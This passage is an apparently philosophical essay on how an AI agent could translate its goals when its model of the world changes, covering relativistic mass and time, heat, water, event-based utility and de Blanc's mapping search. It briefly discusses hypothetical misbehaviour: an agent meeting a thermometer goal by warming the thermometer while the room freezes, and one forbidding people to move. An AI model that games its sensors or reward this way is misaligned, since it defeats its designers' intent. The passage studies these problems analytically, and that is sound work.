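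The purpose of the limit may determine which mass the agent should use where the orders do not. If the designers imposed the limit to protect a net that stops the containers, momentum matters, and the agent should use relativistic mass. If they imposed it because the station can use only so much grain, the grain's arrival speed is irrelevant, and the agent should use rest mass.

Physicists' current usage would not be a good reason for either choice, because neither the usage nor the arguments behind it bear on whether the net will hold. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been going out of use for about fifteen years and that its opponents simply call rest mass "mass". He attributes the change to practice in particle physics and to arguments about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners. Petkov, in *On Relativistic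 Mass*, discusses a letter in which Einstein objected to speaking of the relativistic mass of a moving body.

Philosophers still argue about partial reference. Thorsteinsson finds that a later version of the idea, by Christina McLeish, gives scientific realists "a deeply confused semantics". But this dispute is about what past scientists were referring to. The agent needs only a list of candidates and a way to check whether they agree about the case it faces.

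### An agent that maximises pleasure over time

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined an agent that aims to maximise pleasure over time and has always believed in Newtonian physics. It then discovers that its world is relativistic. Armstrong suggested that, depending on how its goal changed, the agent might accelerate happy humans to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move. He did not work the example out, but simple arithmetic shows how each outcome could happen.

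The example is not an easy one for a defender of continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "time", along with "mass" and "length", among the Newtonian terms that Feyerabend thought incommensurable with their relativistic counterparts. In Newton's physics there is a single time for everyone. In relativity, a traveller who leaves Earth at a steady speed v and later returns at the same speed has aged less than the people who stayed behind:

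traveller's own time = Earth time × √(1 − v²/c²)

The table gives the results for a journey that takes ten years by clocks on Earth, ignoring gravity and the short periods of acceleration.

| Speed | Traveller's own time | Difference from Earth time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s (an airliner) | almost exactly 10 years | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 0.1c | 9.95 years | 18 days |
| 0.6c | 8 years | 2 years |
| 0.99c | 1.4 years | 8.6 years |

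As v becomes small compared with c, the square root approaches 1 and the two times approach the exact equality that holds in Newton's physics, which is the limiting case.

Kuhn denied that such calculations make Newton's theory a special case of Einstein's. In a passage from his 1962 book that Sankey quotes, he holds, like Feyerabend, that the measurements of mass agree at low speeds but the concepts differ. He would presumably have said the same of time. But agreement in measurement is enough for the agent, because it chooses between plans by comparing their scores, and two concepts that give the same scores lead to the same choices.

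The scores differ slightly, but small differences rarely matter. Suppose two ways of scoring never differ by more than ε on any plan. Then if one plan beats another by more than 2ε on the first way of scoring, it also wins on the second. For someone who spends ten years on airliners, ε is 0.1 milliseconds of pleasure. The choice between own time and Earth time could therefore affect the agent's decision only if two plans for that person differed by no more than 0.2 milliseconds of pleasure, which is less than an extra mouthful of lunch would add.

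At high speeds the choice matters a great deal, and its effect depends on whether the goal has a deadline. The next table assumes that people enjoy themselves equally at every moment they experience.

| What the agent has to maximise | If it counts own time | If it counts Earth time |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure during the next ten Earth years | Keep people at home, because a traveller at 0.6c has only 8 years of pleasure | Speed makes no difference, because everyone gets 10 years |
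| Pleasure over a life that lasts 80 years by the person's own clock | Speed makes no difference, because everyone gets 80 years | Send people away as fast as possible, because the same life lasts 100 Earth years at 0.6c and 567 at 0.99c |

Both of Armstrong's outcomes appear here. An agent that counts people's own time up to a deadline in Earth years has a reason to stop them from moving. An agent that counts Earth time over people's whole lives has a reason to send them off at nearly the speed of light.

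Pleasure happens in a person's brain, which is a good reason to measure it in that person's own time. Seen from Earth, everything in a fast traveller's body slows down together, so an 80-year life at 0.99c contains as many meals, songs and conversations as the same life at home. While the traveller listens to a song, clocks on Earth advance about seven times as far as the traveller's watch, but the traveller doesn't hear any more music. An agent that measured pleasure in Earth time would credit that song with about seven times as much pleasure as the same song heard on Earth. The agent's designers never had to choose between the two times, but they would surely have agreed that distant clocks don't affect how enjoyable a song is.

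Another disadvantage of Earth time is that Earth's clocks have no special status in relativity. Someone on another rocket would measure a different length for the same life, so the agent would need a reason to prefer Earth's measurement, but all observers agree about how much the traveller ages.

The argument from pleasure doesn't settle how to translate the deadline, however. If the designers asked for as much pleasure as possible "in the next ten years", they could have meant ten years on Earth's calendar or ten years of each person's life. Earth's calendar makes sense if they had a particular date in mind, and the agent would then have some reason to keep people at home. Kitcher's point about "dephlogisticated air" also applies, because "time" in the amount of pleasure and "time" in the deadline may need different translations, even within a single goal.

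### Rescuing the utility function

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that discovering what a thing is made of should not, by default, change how much we value it. He compares this principle to the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations, as Copernicus's theory had to account for the Sun rising every morning. On this view, an agent whose goal mentions something that does not exist, such as phlogiston or Newton's universal time, should look for the best substitute rather than conclude that it has nothing left to care about.

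Yudkowsky asks readers to pretend that humans value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm themselves. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but imagining the particles colliding gives people no feeling of warmth. They might despair because they think the universe contains no real warmth, or they might conclude that warmth has parts, that there is as much of it as ever, and that they can go on valuing it.

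He has several reasons for preferring the second response. Our emotions respond to the picture of the world we are born with, so we should expect an unfamiliar picture of the same thing to leave us cold, and our lack of feeling is no evidence that warmth is absent. He also points out that "there is really no such thing as heat" contains a hidden value judgement. It assumes that only basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable, while science has shown only that heat is not one of them. Anyone who adopts that standard is bound to be disappointed, because we never had any reason to expect physics at its lowest level to match the concepts humans start with.

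The second response also preserves ordinary judgements. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery still does afterwards. For harder cases, Yudkowsky suggests asking what people would value if they had grown up knowing the new theory and nobody had told them to be upset by it.

The principle is only a default. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, they would discover that these were two different things. They could value both, or they might decide that they had never really cared about one of them. Identifying heat with moving particles also needs care, because someone who transferred the value of warmth to all energy of motion would end up valuing a cool block of copper for its fast electrons. Yudkowsky's word "disordered" excludes most of this motion, which is not thermal disorder and would remain even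 at absolute zero.

Sometimes the old goal rests on a mistake, and it is best to go back to what came before it. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had decided that caloric was what made warmth good, and then learned that it does not exist. It would make more sense for them to return to the liking for warmth that had led them to care about caloric, and translate that, than to look for the nearest thing to caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. He calls going back in this way "rewind and rescue". There is usually something to return to. *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, by Schurz and Votsis, finds substantial structural continuity between the caloric and kinetic theories of heat, and between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning.

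Yudkowsky applies the same idea to someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then loses their faith. They can give up the theory and return to the feelings about right and wrong that they had used it to explain. This helps a believer who cared about God's will partly for the sake of kindness or justice, but not one who wanted above all to please God, because that person had no earlier concern to recover.

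Yudkowsky says that nothing forces anyone to rescue a value. In his example, a person confused about whether warmth still matters could either stop caring about it or come to value the motion of particles as they had valued warmth. Someone who had reached either result would not want to switch to the other, so a desire for consistency gives no reason to choose one over the other. He also grants that the "should" in "we should rescue our values" is a concept that may need rescuing, and that one could call this circular.

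The rescue is therefore a choice, but the confused person has reasons for it. They still like warm summers, and Yudkowsky appeals to intuitions of that kind when he says it does not seem sensible to resolve the confusion by caring about nothing. This will not persuade someone who has already stopped caring, but that person no longer has the goal in question. Anyone who still has to decide does so before the change is complete, while their old preferences still count.

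An AI may lack this safeguard. Yudkowsky notes that humans cannot rewrite their own minds, so a person who has been half persuaded to stop valuing warmth keeps the old feelings and may "snap out of it". An agent that can rewrite its goal could lose the value permanently. And if its designers gave it only a table of scores for the states of the old ontology, it would have no earlier liking for warmth to return to. The designers would have to make rescuing old values the default and record why they chose the scores.

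### How many candidates remain

The shared domain gives the agent one answer for almost every decision it might face there, but agreement in that domain alone would leave infinitely many answers everywhere else. For example, a body's rest mass multiplied by any power of 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is almost exactly Newton's mass at low speeds. If agreement at low speeds were the agent's only guide, the pessimist would be right about high speeds.

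The agent can eliminate most of these formulas because they do nothing that Newton's mass did. The power 0 gives rest mass, which is the same for all observers. The power 1 gives relativistic mass, which yields momentum when multiplied by velocity. The power 3 gives a body's resistance to being accelerated in the direction it is already moving. Einstein called this "longitudinal mass" in 1905, though Petkov notes that he later avoided the whole idea of relativistic mass. At 0.6c, longitudinal mass is 1.95 times the rest mass. The list of candidates is therefore slightly longer than Field's two, but it excludes the power 17, which would serve no purpose that users of Newton's physics had.

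The list stays short only if the agent retains the original goal. Kitcher observes that the ways scientists use a term to refer can change gradually until none of the original ways is left, even though each stage overlaps with the one before. A goal could drift in the same way over several changes of theory, even if each translation is reasonable. To guard against this, the agent should go back to the designers' own judgements each time instead of relying only on its latest translation.

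The agent also has to know where the shared domain ends, and familiarity does not reliably show this. Relativity makes no practical difference at any speed people have travelled, but classical physics makes wrong predictions about the electrons in a copper pan. An agent that still remembers its old theory can calculate where the two theories' predictions diverge and check whether the remaining candidate translations would rank its plans differently. If they would, and the purpose of the goal does not decide between them, the agent has to ask its designers. How often it has to ask depends on how far its plans take it from the conditions in which its designers formed the goal.

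## The case that goals need not be translated

Pessimists and defenders of continuity both assume that an agent with a new theory needs a new statement of its goal. There are at least five ways to challenge this. An agent could keep its old theory alongside the new one. Its goal could be about its own sensor readings, or about whatever its designers were pointing at when they gave it the goal. Its goal could also be about events it already knows how to describe, and leave out the underlying physics. Or it could treat its designers as speakers of a foreign language and look for ways to cooperate with them even if nothing they say has an exact equivalent.

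Most of these ideas come from people who were not writing about ontological crises, so applying them to goals extends their work. Whichever approach the agent takes, it still has to choose between plans by using its goal to rank the outcomes its new theory predicts. To do that, it has to connect predictions in the new vocabulary to values that came from the old one, and whatever connects them functions as a mapping.

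### Keeping both theories

Kuhn once described historians' work on old theories as a special kind of translation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later withdrew this and called it language learning. As he put it in 1990, the process "produces bilinguals, not translators". For example, a historian who reads Aristotle's physics finds that the word usually rendered as "motion" covers growth as well as change of place, so an acorn that becomes an oak is in motion. The historian can learn to use the word this way without finding a modern synonym.

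An agent could be bilingual too, using its new model to predict outcomes and its old model to evaluate them. Its goal would stay in the language its designers wrote it in.

Kuhn warned in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that bilinguals, who add an old vocabulary to their own, must keep the two apart, and that everyone in a conversation has to know which one is in use. Historians can manage this because they never have to act on Aristotle's physics. An agent has to use both vocabularies in every decision, because it must predict outcomes in one and evaluate them in the other.

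The obvious way to connect the two models is through sensor readings, since both models predict those. The agent would first use the new model to predict what readings a plan would produce. It would then ask the old model which old states best explain those readings, and score those states with its original utility function. If y is a new state, x an old state and s a sequence of readings, the first two steps give

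φ(x | y) = Σₛ P₁(s | y) × P₀(x | s)

where P₁ stands for the new model's probabilities and P₀ for the old model's. But this φ is a mapping from new states to probability distributions over old ones, so the bilingual agent has translated its goal after all. The mapping has real merits. It doesn't depend on labels, and it should preserve the old judgements in the shared domain, where the old model explains the readings well.

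Keeping the old model for evaluation works much less well when that model assigns the readings a probability close to zero. Suppose the agent that maximises pleasure over time still evaluates outcomes with its Newtonian model, and considers sending someone on a journey of ten Earth years at 0.6c. The traveller's watch will count only eight years. Suppose also that the Newtonian model assigns a probability of one in a million to the watch losing two years, and one in a billion to the traveller being frozen for two years with the watch stopped. Both are negligible before the journey, but if nothing else in the model explains the reading, the faulty watch is a thousand times more likely than the freezing, and the agent credits the traveller with ten years of pleasure. It would have credited eight if the designers had happened to reverse the two probabilities.

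Those numbers determine how the agent values fast travel, though nobody chose them with relativity in mind. More evidence could help. If the traveller's hair and memories also fitted eight years, the old model would need several separate faults to explain them, so freezing would become the better explanation. The agent would then have the right number, but only because the old model happened to include a false explanation that produces it. If the old model gave the reading zero probability, it could not explain the reading and the plan would get no score, which would at least show that the old model does not cover the case.

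There may also be no single old theory to keep. Kuhn describes two ways students can learn Newton's "mass". They can learn it together with Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then discover the law of gravity by experiment, or they can learn it together with the law of gravity and discover the second law. The two groups agree about everything as long as the world behaves as expected. But if observations of the Moon's orbit conflicted with the theory, the first group could consider changing only the law of gravity, and the other group only the second law. Similarly, two agents might appear to have kept the same old theory but then evaluate a strange outcome differently.

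Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an agent can never abandon its ontology if its designers specify both its utility function and its prior (the agent's initial probabilities) in that ontology. As surprising evidence arrives, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, models the new observations using the original ontology's concepts. Its utility function still applies unchanged, although it may no longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended.

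In an extreme case, a Newtonian agent that saw the results of quantum experiments might conclude that a vast Newtonian computer was simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to its sensors. If its goal was to keep a room at 20 degrees, it would have to decide whether the room was a pattern in the computer's memory or a place near the computer. The goal would still be well defined for every arrangement of Newtonian atoms, but whether it was met would depend on which atoms counted as the room. The agent would therefore keep its old ontology but still face the same kind of choice that a change of ontology would have required.

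### Goals about sensor readings

An agent's percepts are the inputs it receives from its sensors. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent changes its theory, so a utility function over those sequences stays defined. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc adds that humans and other animals partly rely on a similar kind of learning.

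This option removes the need for a mapping between ontologies. De Blanc rejects it because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. He would rather specify the intended changes directly in the utility function than leave them to an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

If the temperature agent's goal were to have its thermometer read 20 degrees, it could adopt quantum theory without difficulty. But it could achieve that goal by dipping the thermometer in warm water while the room froze. To prevent this, the designers have to decide which instruments to install, where to put them and how to protect them. Those decisions determine which readings stand for which states of the world, so the designers make the mapping themselves, in hardware, using whatever theory they have at the time.

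A better theory may even make the proxy worse. An agent that understands its thermometer in more detail knows more ways to change the reading without changing the room's temperature. The goal is still fully defined, but it is less closely connected to what the designers wanted.

The kinds of percepts an agent receives can also change. De Blanc assumes in his algorithm that the agent's sensors stay the same, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces them. An agent that exchanged its thermometer for a heat-sensitive camera would receive readings that its goal did not score, so it would need a rule for matching them to the old ones.

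### Aiming at whatever the sample is

Designers could also point at something and tell the agent to aim at that, whatever it turns out to be. This idea comes from the causal theory of reference, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a complicated compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks the same as water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, but Putnam argued that "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids the speakers were in contact with.

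This view is appealing when applied to goals. Suppose designers in 1750 show an agent a bucket of pond water and tell it to keep a fish tank full of this liquid. When the agent later learns about hydrogen and oxygen, its goal stays the same, and it just knows more about the liquid it has been supplying.

But the bucket does not determine what counts as more of the same. In a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, Putnam notes that someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" presupposes a relation of sameness, such as being the same liquid. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke required most of the original sample to belong to "one uniform substance or kind". This condition does not select a single kind for the pond water, because almost all of it belongs to each of three kinds: liquid, H₂O, and liquid H₂O.

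Kuhn used this point against Putnam's causal theory of reference. Chemists in 1750 regarded water as an element that was liquid by nature, so they did not count ice or steam as water. The modern term "H₂O" covers all three. An agent that took H₂O to be the relevant kind could therefore fill the fish tank with ice. It could aim at liquid H₂O instead, but Kuhn observed that once a kind needs two properties, it is hard to see why it should not need three or four. The causal theory then leaves open which properties are essential, the question it was supposed to settle.

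Kuhn also asked whether heavy water is really water. Its molecules contain deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It looks like ordinary water, and chemists treat it as a form of the same compound, but fish die in it if it is nearly pure. The designers could not have meant to include or exclude heavy water, because nobody in 1750 had heard of it.

Some samples do determine what a word refers to. Kuhn granted that the causal theory comes very close to working for gold, because a single property, having atomic number 79, picks out almost everything people have ever called gold. An agent told to guard a heap of gold would not need that goal translated. Kuhn also said that the everyday use of "water" has been much like that of "gold", and that the trouble arises in the language of scientists and philosophers. So a change of theory may cause few problems for designers who use everyday words for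 familiar substances.

Even so, the designers may not have cared which kind a sample belonged to. Suppose an agent accompanies human settlers to Twin Earth with orders to keep them supplied with water. On Putnam's account, the lakes there contain XYZ rather than water, so the agent could not use them to fulfil its orders, even though XYZ would quench the settlers' thirst. The designers should have told it to supply something that affects people the way the sample does.

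They would therefore have to choose in what respect new supplies must match the sample. This serves the same purpose as choosing a mapping, but it is much easier than scoring every state by hand, because one choice covers every future supply.

The choice can also go out of date. Kuhn objected that XYZ is impossible according to modern chemistry, since such a complicated molecule would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures. Travellers who found lakes of it should conclude that something was badly wrong with chemical theory. In the theory that replaced it, "H₂O" might no longer refer to the water on Earth, and designers who had specified "the same compound" would then face another ontological crisis.

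### Valuing events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski traces part of the difficulty to "reductive utility", the assumption that an agent's utility function must score complete states of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on arrangements of quarks. When the agent's theory of physics changes, its designers have to rebuild the detector.

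Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns values to events. An event is anything the agent can describe, such as "the fish are alive", and the agent never has to specify a complete world. The framework's axioms assume that the agent can always divide an event into more detailed ones. Fish and tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from its sensor data.

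This is an advantage in some ontological crises. An agent that values the event "the fish are alive" can move from classical to quantum physics and value that event just as much, as long as it can still tell whether the fish are alive. It can know what it wants without working out which quantum states correspond to living fish.

The harder case is an event that a new theory divides. The framework requires the value of an event to be the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both happen, then

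V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the event is "the tank is full of water", and the agent values it at 10. The agent then learns about heavy water, and thinks the water in the tank is equally likely to be ordinary or heavy. The values of the two possibilities must average 10. The agent is coherent if both are worth 10, if ordinary water is worth 20 and heavy water 0, or if ordinary water is worth −80 and heavy water 100. These three agents would treat a delivery of heavy water very differently, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

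For a tank of fish, the most sensible values are probably 10 for ordinary water and 0 for heavy water. These average 5, so they fail the test if the value of the whole event stays at 10. But the designers chose that 10 while thinking of water that fish can live in, so the agent has a good reason to lower it to 5, which makes its values coherent again. The axioms require the three values to fit together but don't specify which of them the agent should hold fixed.

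When one part of an event is unlikely, the constraint barely limits that part's value. If the probability of heavy water is one in a thousand, its value can rise from −1,000 to 1,000 while the value of ordinary water falls only from about 11 to about 9. An agent that could manufacture heavy water in large quantities would have almost no guidance about whether to do so. This is a serious weakness for powerful agents, which may be able to bring about outcomes that were once too rare for anyone to think about.

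A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought the framework offered at best a hint of a solution. In the reviewer's view, a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and explain how observations change the values of those events. The reviewer also doubted that agents need to give up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the reviewer noted, is a theory of agents that keeps utility functions but calculates expected values differently, though the reviewer conceded that it has caveats too.

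Demski favours a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical and logical claims. In this version an agent may revise its values however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit it with bets it is bound to lose. He acknowledges that such an agent could still behave badly, and gives the example of one that gets 10 for pressing a button on any day it chooses and −10 if it never presses it. If waiting brings some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button for ever while coherently believing that it will press it eventually. Demski regards correcting such an agent as an unsolved problem.

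An agent that values events therefore doesn't need to translate its goal as long as its new theory doesn't split any of those events. If the theory does split one, the agent has to choose how to divide the value among the parts, and it needs the same kind of reason for that choice as for choosing a mapping. The designers can make such choices rarer by attaching value to events close to their purpose. If they had valued "the fish are alive", the discovery of heavy water would have given the agent a new fact about fish without making its goal unclear.

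### Finding correspondences and learning new concepts

Cappelen and Dever consider what people could do if an AI's outputs had contents that no human language can express. Davidson would have doubted that we could ever identify such contents, but Cappelen and Dever propose two substitutes for translation, which they call bridging and integration. Both might also help an agent understand its designers' goal.

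*Bridging* means finding a content of one's own that corresponds to the alien one. Sometimes the two are similar or overlap, as when a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. In other cases they share only a function. Cappelen and Dever's example is the word "ouch", which expresses pain without stating a fact. A listener who understood only statements of fact could still treat it as "I am in pain". That doesn't mean quite the same thing, but it would let the listener understand most of what was going on.

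They suggest looking for such matches by asking what contents do for us, such as helping us explain actions or change other people's beliefs. They warn that this list comes from human life and would need to be more general to apply to AI systems.

Bridging still requires choosing a mapping, and Cappelen and Dever themselves describe it that way. But it adds a reason for the choice, since the best match is the content that plays the same role as the old content. A goal's purpose provides the same kind of reason, and it settled the choice between rest mass and relativistic mass in the example of the space station's dock.

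*Integration* means acquiring the alien content oneself. The easiest method is to define a new word by reference to whoever already has the concept. Cappelen and Dever imagine a word "gloobish", which people might define as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". They call this semantic deference and think it is of little use, because it gives people nothing they could not already get by quoting the system. In metasemantic deference, "gloobish" would mean the feature itself, and the AI's usage would only explain how the word came to mean it.

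An agent could defer to its designers in either way. If its goal were "keep the room at whatever temperature the designers mean by 'comfortable'", the wording could stay the same however the agent's theory of physics changed. But the agent would still have to find out what the designers meant, and its new theory might describe people and their meanings in unfamiliar terms. It would then face the same problem about the designers instead of about temperature. With metasemantic deference, the agent would have the concept of comfort itself and could recognise comfortable rooms without consulting anyone.

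Cappelen and Dever are not sure that people can defer to AI systems in this deeper way. Deference may involve respect for someone who knows more about the subject, and an AI may not know anything in the ordinary sense. This worry matters less when an agent defers to people about what they wanted, since people usually know more about that than the agent does. But Cappelen and Dever also ask whether deference can pass on meanings at all between a human language and an alien one, and this doubt applies whichever side defers.

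Designers could instead learn the agent's new concepts. In Cappelen and Dever's example, a system investigating falling lifespans finds signs of the crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. Suppose health officials had told it to eliminate disease. The factor might not count as a disease, or as anything else the officials had a word for. If they could learn the category, perhaps from examples, they could decide for themselves whether to eliminate the factor and whether doing so would be worth losing the birds.

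The officials would not need a mapping, because they would write a goal directly in the new ontology. De Blanc thought that programmers could do this only for an ontology they understand, and integration would give the officials that understanding. But this would be a new decision, and their reasons for it would have to come from whatever had made them want to eliminate disease.

Whether people could learn such a category depends on what gives the AI's concepts their content. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if the content comes from causal interaction with other users of the concept, people may only need to work with the system for a while. If it depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may never learn the category, because an AI system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

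## Whether the structure of two models fixes the mapping between them

In the examples so far, the reasons for choosing a mapping have often come from the goal's purpose or from what its designers would have said, rather than from the agent's models. If the models were enough to determine the mapping, the agent could translate its goal by calculation, even if its designers had died without explaining what the goal was for. De Blanc tried to translate goals this way, which pessimists say is impossible.

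### De Blanc's search for the best mapping

De Blanc works with finite state models, each with a fixed list of states that the agent never sees directly. At each step the agent acts, and the probability of moving to each state depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

Two kinds of matrix describe a model completely. Each action x has a *transition matrix* Tˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next state given one current state. A single *output matrix* A lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. A model with n states, m actions and s possible readings therefore has m transition matrices of size n × n and one output matrix of size s × n.

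The mapping φ is another table. Each column represents a new state and gives a probability distribution over the old states. De Blanc adds a second table that maps old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it may not be the exact inverse of φ.

These two tables let the agent use each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of action x in the new model, the agent can use φ to translate its current state into the old ontology, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back. The product of these steps, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models' sensor predictions should also match, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.

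De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as q gives less probability to things that p says will happen. It is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. To compare two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

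Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The last two terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words rather than his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The printed version must be a slip, because A₀ turns old states into sensor readings, and φ⁻¹ cannot translate a sensor reading.

The names of the states don't appear in this sum, so the method passes the test about labels. It does take the agent's actions and sensor readings as fixed, and uses them to compare the models. It uses only the signals that go to the agent's motors and come back from its sensors, so it doesn't need reports of observations, which Feyerabend thought also change their meaning with the theory.

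De Blanc imagined programmers using such a method before switching an agent on. They would write a utility function for one ontology they understood, define a family of other ontologies, and have the goal translated into all of them. This would prevent an ontological crisis only if the family included every ontology the agent might later adopt.

### The corridor with a fifth square

De Blanc's test case is the agent that models its corridor as four squares and then learns it has five. The agent can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

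To find a mapping, de Blanc used hill-climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that improve the total. Starting from random tables, it found several local optima, which are mappings that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs was this φ:

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
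| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row also gives the translation of a goal. If the agent's old goal was to stand on a certain square, the row for that square lists the scores of the new squares. The bottom row gives the right end of the longer corridor a score of 1 and every other square 0, which de Blanc thought intuitively correct. He allowed that someone might conceivably prefer the agent to stop one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected.

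The table shows what happens to a goal about an inner square, which he did not work out. The goal "Stand on square 2" gives a score of 1 to the new square 2 and 0.503 to the new middle square. The agent will go to square 2 if it can, and will treat the middle square as about half as good if it can't.

Whether that is sensible depends on why the programmers chose square 2, which was one step from the left end of the old corridor and two steps from the right. No square in the new corridor is both. If the programmers wanted the agent next to a power socket at the left end, it should go to the new square 2, and the middle square is worthless. If they wanted it two steps from a door at the right end, it should stand in the middle, and the translated goal sends it to the wrong place. The two models contain no information about sockets or doors, so a better search could not fix this.

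The mapping preserves a goal that treats the inner squares alike. For example, "Stay away from both ends" gives the middle square 0.503 + 0.496, which is 1 apart from rounding, and gives each of its neighbours 1.

The slight preference for square 2 over square 3 is arbitrary. Swapping left and right in both corridors leaves the total unchanged, so the mirror image of de Blanc's mapping, which splits the middle square 0.496 to 0.503, is exactly as good. Which of the two the program reports depends on where its search starts.

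The middle square is also where the simulation works worst. An agent on the new square 4 that moves left should arrive in the middle. If it predicts the result through the old model, φ sends it to the old square 3 and the move takes it to the old square 2. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ then translates that as the new square 2 with probability 0.715 and the middle with probability 0.270. This prediction adds about 1.9 bits to the total. Four squares cannot hold all the information in five, so an agent that starts in the middle and is mapped to the old ontology and back returns to the middle with probability only 0.276. De Blanc's comment that the agent can nearly recover its initial information after such a round trip is true of the ends but not of the middle.

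### A tie that no search can break

The corridor example has a single best mapping or, at worst, two mirror-image mappings that differ by less than one per cent. In a smaller example, which is not de Blanc's, two opposite mappings tie.

Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box, and a machine turns it over whenever the agent does anything. No sensor shows which side is up. The old model has two states, heads and tails, and every action swaps them. The agent then adopts a new model with the same structure, whose states are a and b. The transition matrix of both models is

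T = ( 0 1 ; 1 0 )

where the semicolon separates the rows.

One mapping sends a to heads and b to tails, and the other does the reverse. Both reproduce every transition and sensor reading, so both score zero, the lowest possible total. But if the agent's goal was to have the coin heads up, it would aim for a under the first mapping and b under the second. A mapping that sends each new state to heads and tails with equal probability scores 4 bits for each available action, so de Blanc's method would return one of the first two instead.

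The choice of mapping makes no difference in this world, because the coin turns over whatever the agent does. It would matter if the agent could also wait, but both mappings would still fit equally well, because waiting leaves the coin's state unchanged under either one.

The same thing happens whenever the old model has a symmetry, which is a rearrangement of its states that leaves all the transition and sensor probabilities unchanged. Applying the rearrangement after any mapping produces another mapping with the same total. The choice between the two mappings doesn't matter if the goal gives the same score to the states the symmetry exchanges. For example, either mapping would do if the agent wanted the coin to stay in the box. The structure of the models can therefore fix the translation of some goals, but not of a goal that distinguishes between states the symmetry exchanges.

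The agent's history might determine which mapping to use. If the designers put the coin into the box heads up, and the new model implies that it started in state a, then that is a good reason to map a to heads, and it doesn't depend on labels. De Blanc's formula can't take this into account, because it compares transitions and readings but not starting states. If nobody knows how the coin started, the choice between the mappings is arbitrary. The agent could give a and b equal scores, but this would amount to abandoning the goal.

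### Concepts that every rival model must contain

De Blanc's method compares two particular models, but an agent's designers would rather know, before anyone has thought of the new theory, which goals will survive. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem that partly answers that question.

"Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies" considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain their observations differently. Each agent's model contains a latent variable, a quantity that is not directly observed but explains the observations. The paper examines when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever model the second agent has.

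The answer involves two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The latent variable Λ satisfies *redundancy* if either observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*.

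One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. The temperature satisfies redundancy because we can estimate it very precisely by measuring either chunk. It also satisfies mediation because, once we know the temperature, knowing how the molecules in one chunk are arranged gives us practically no information about their arrangement in the other.

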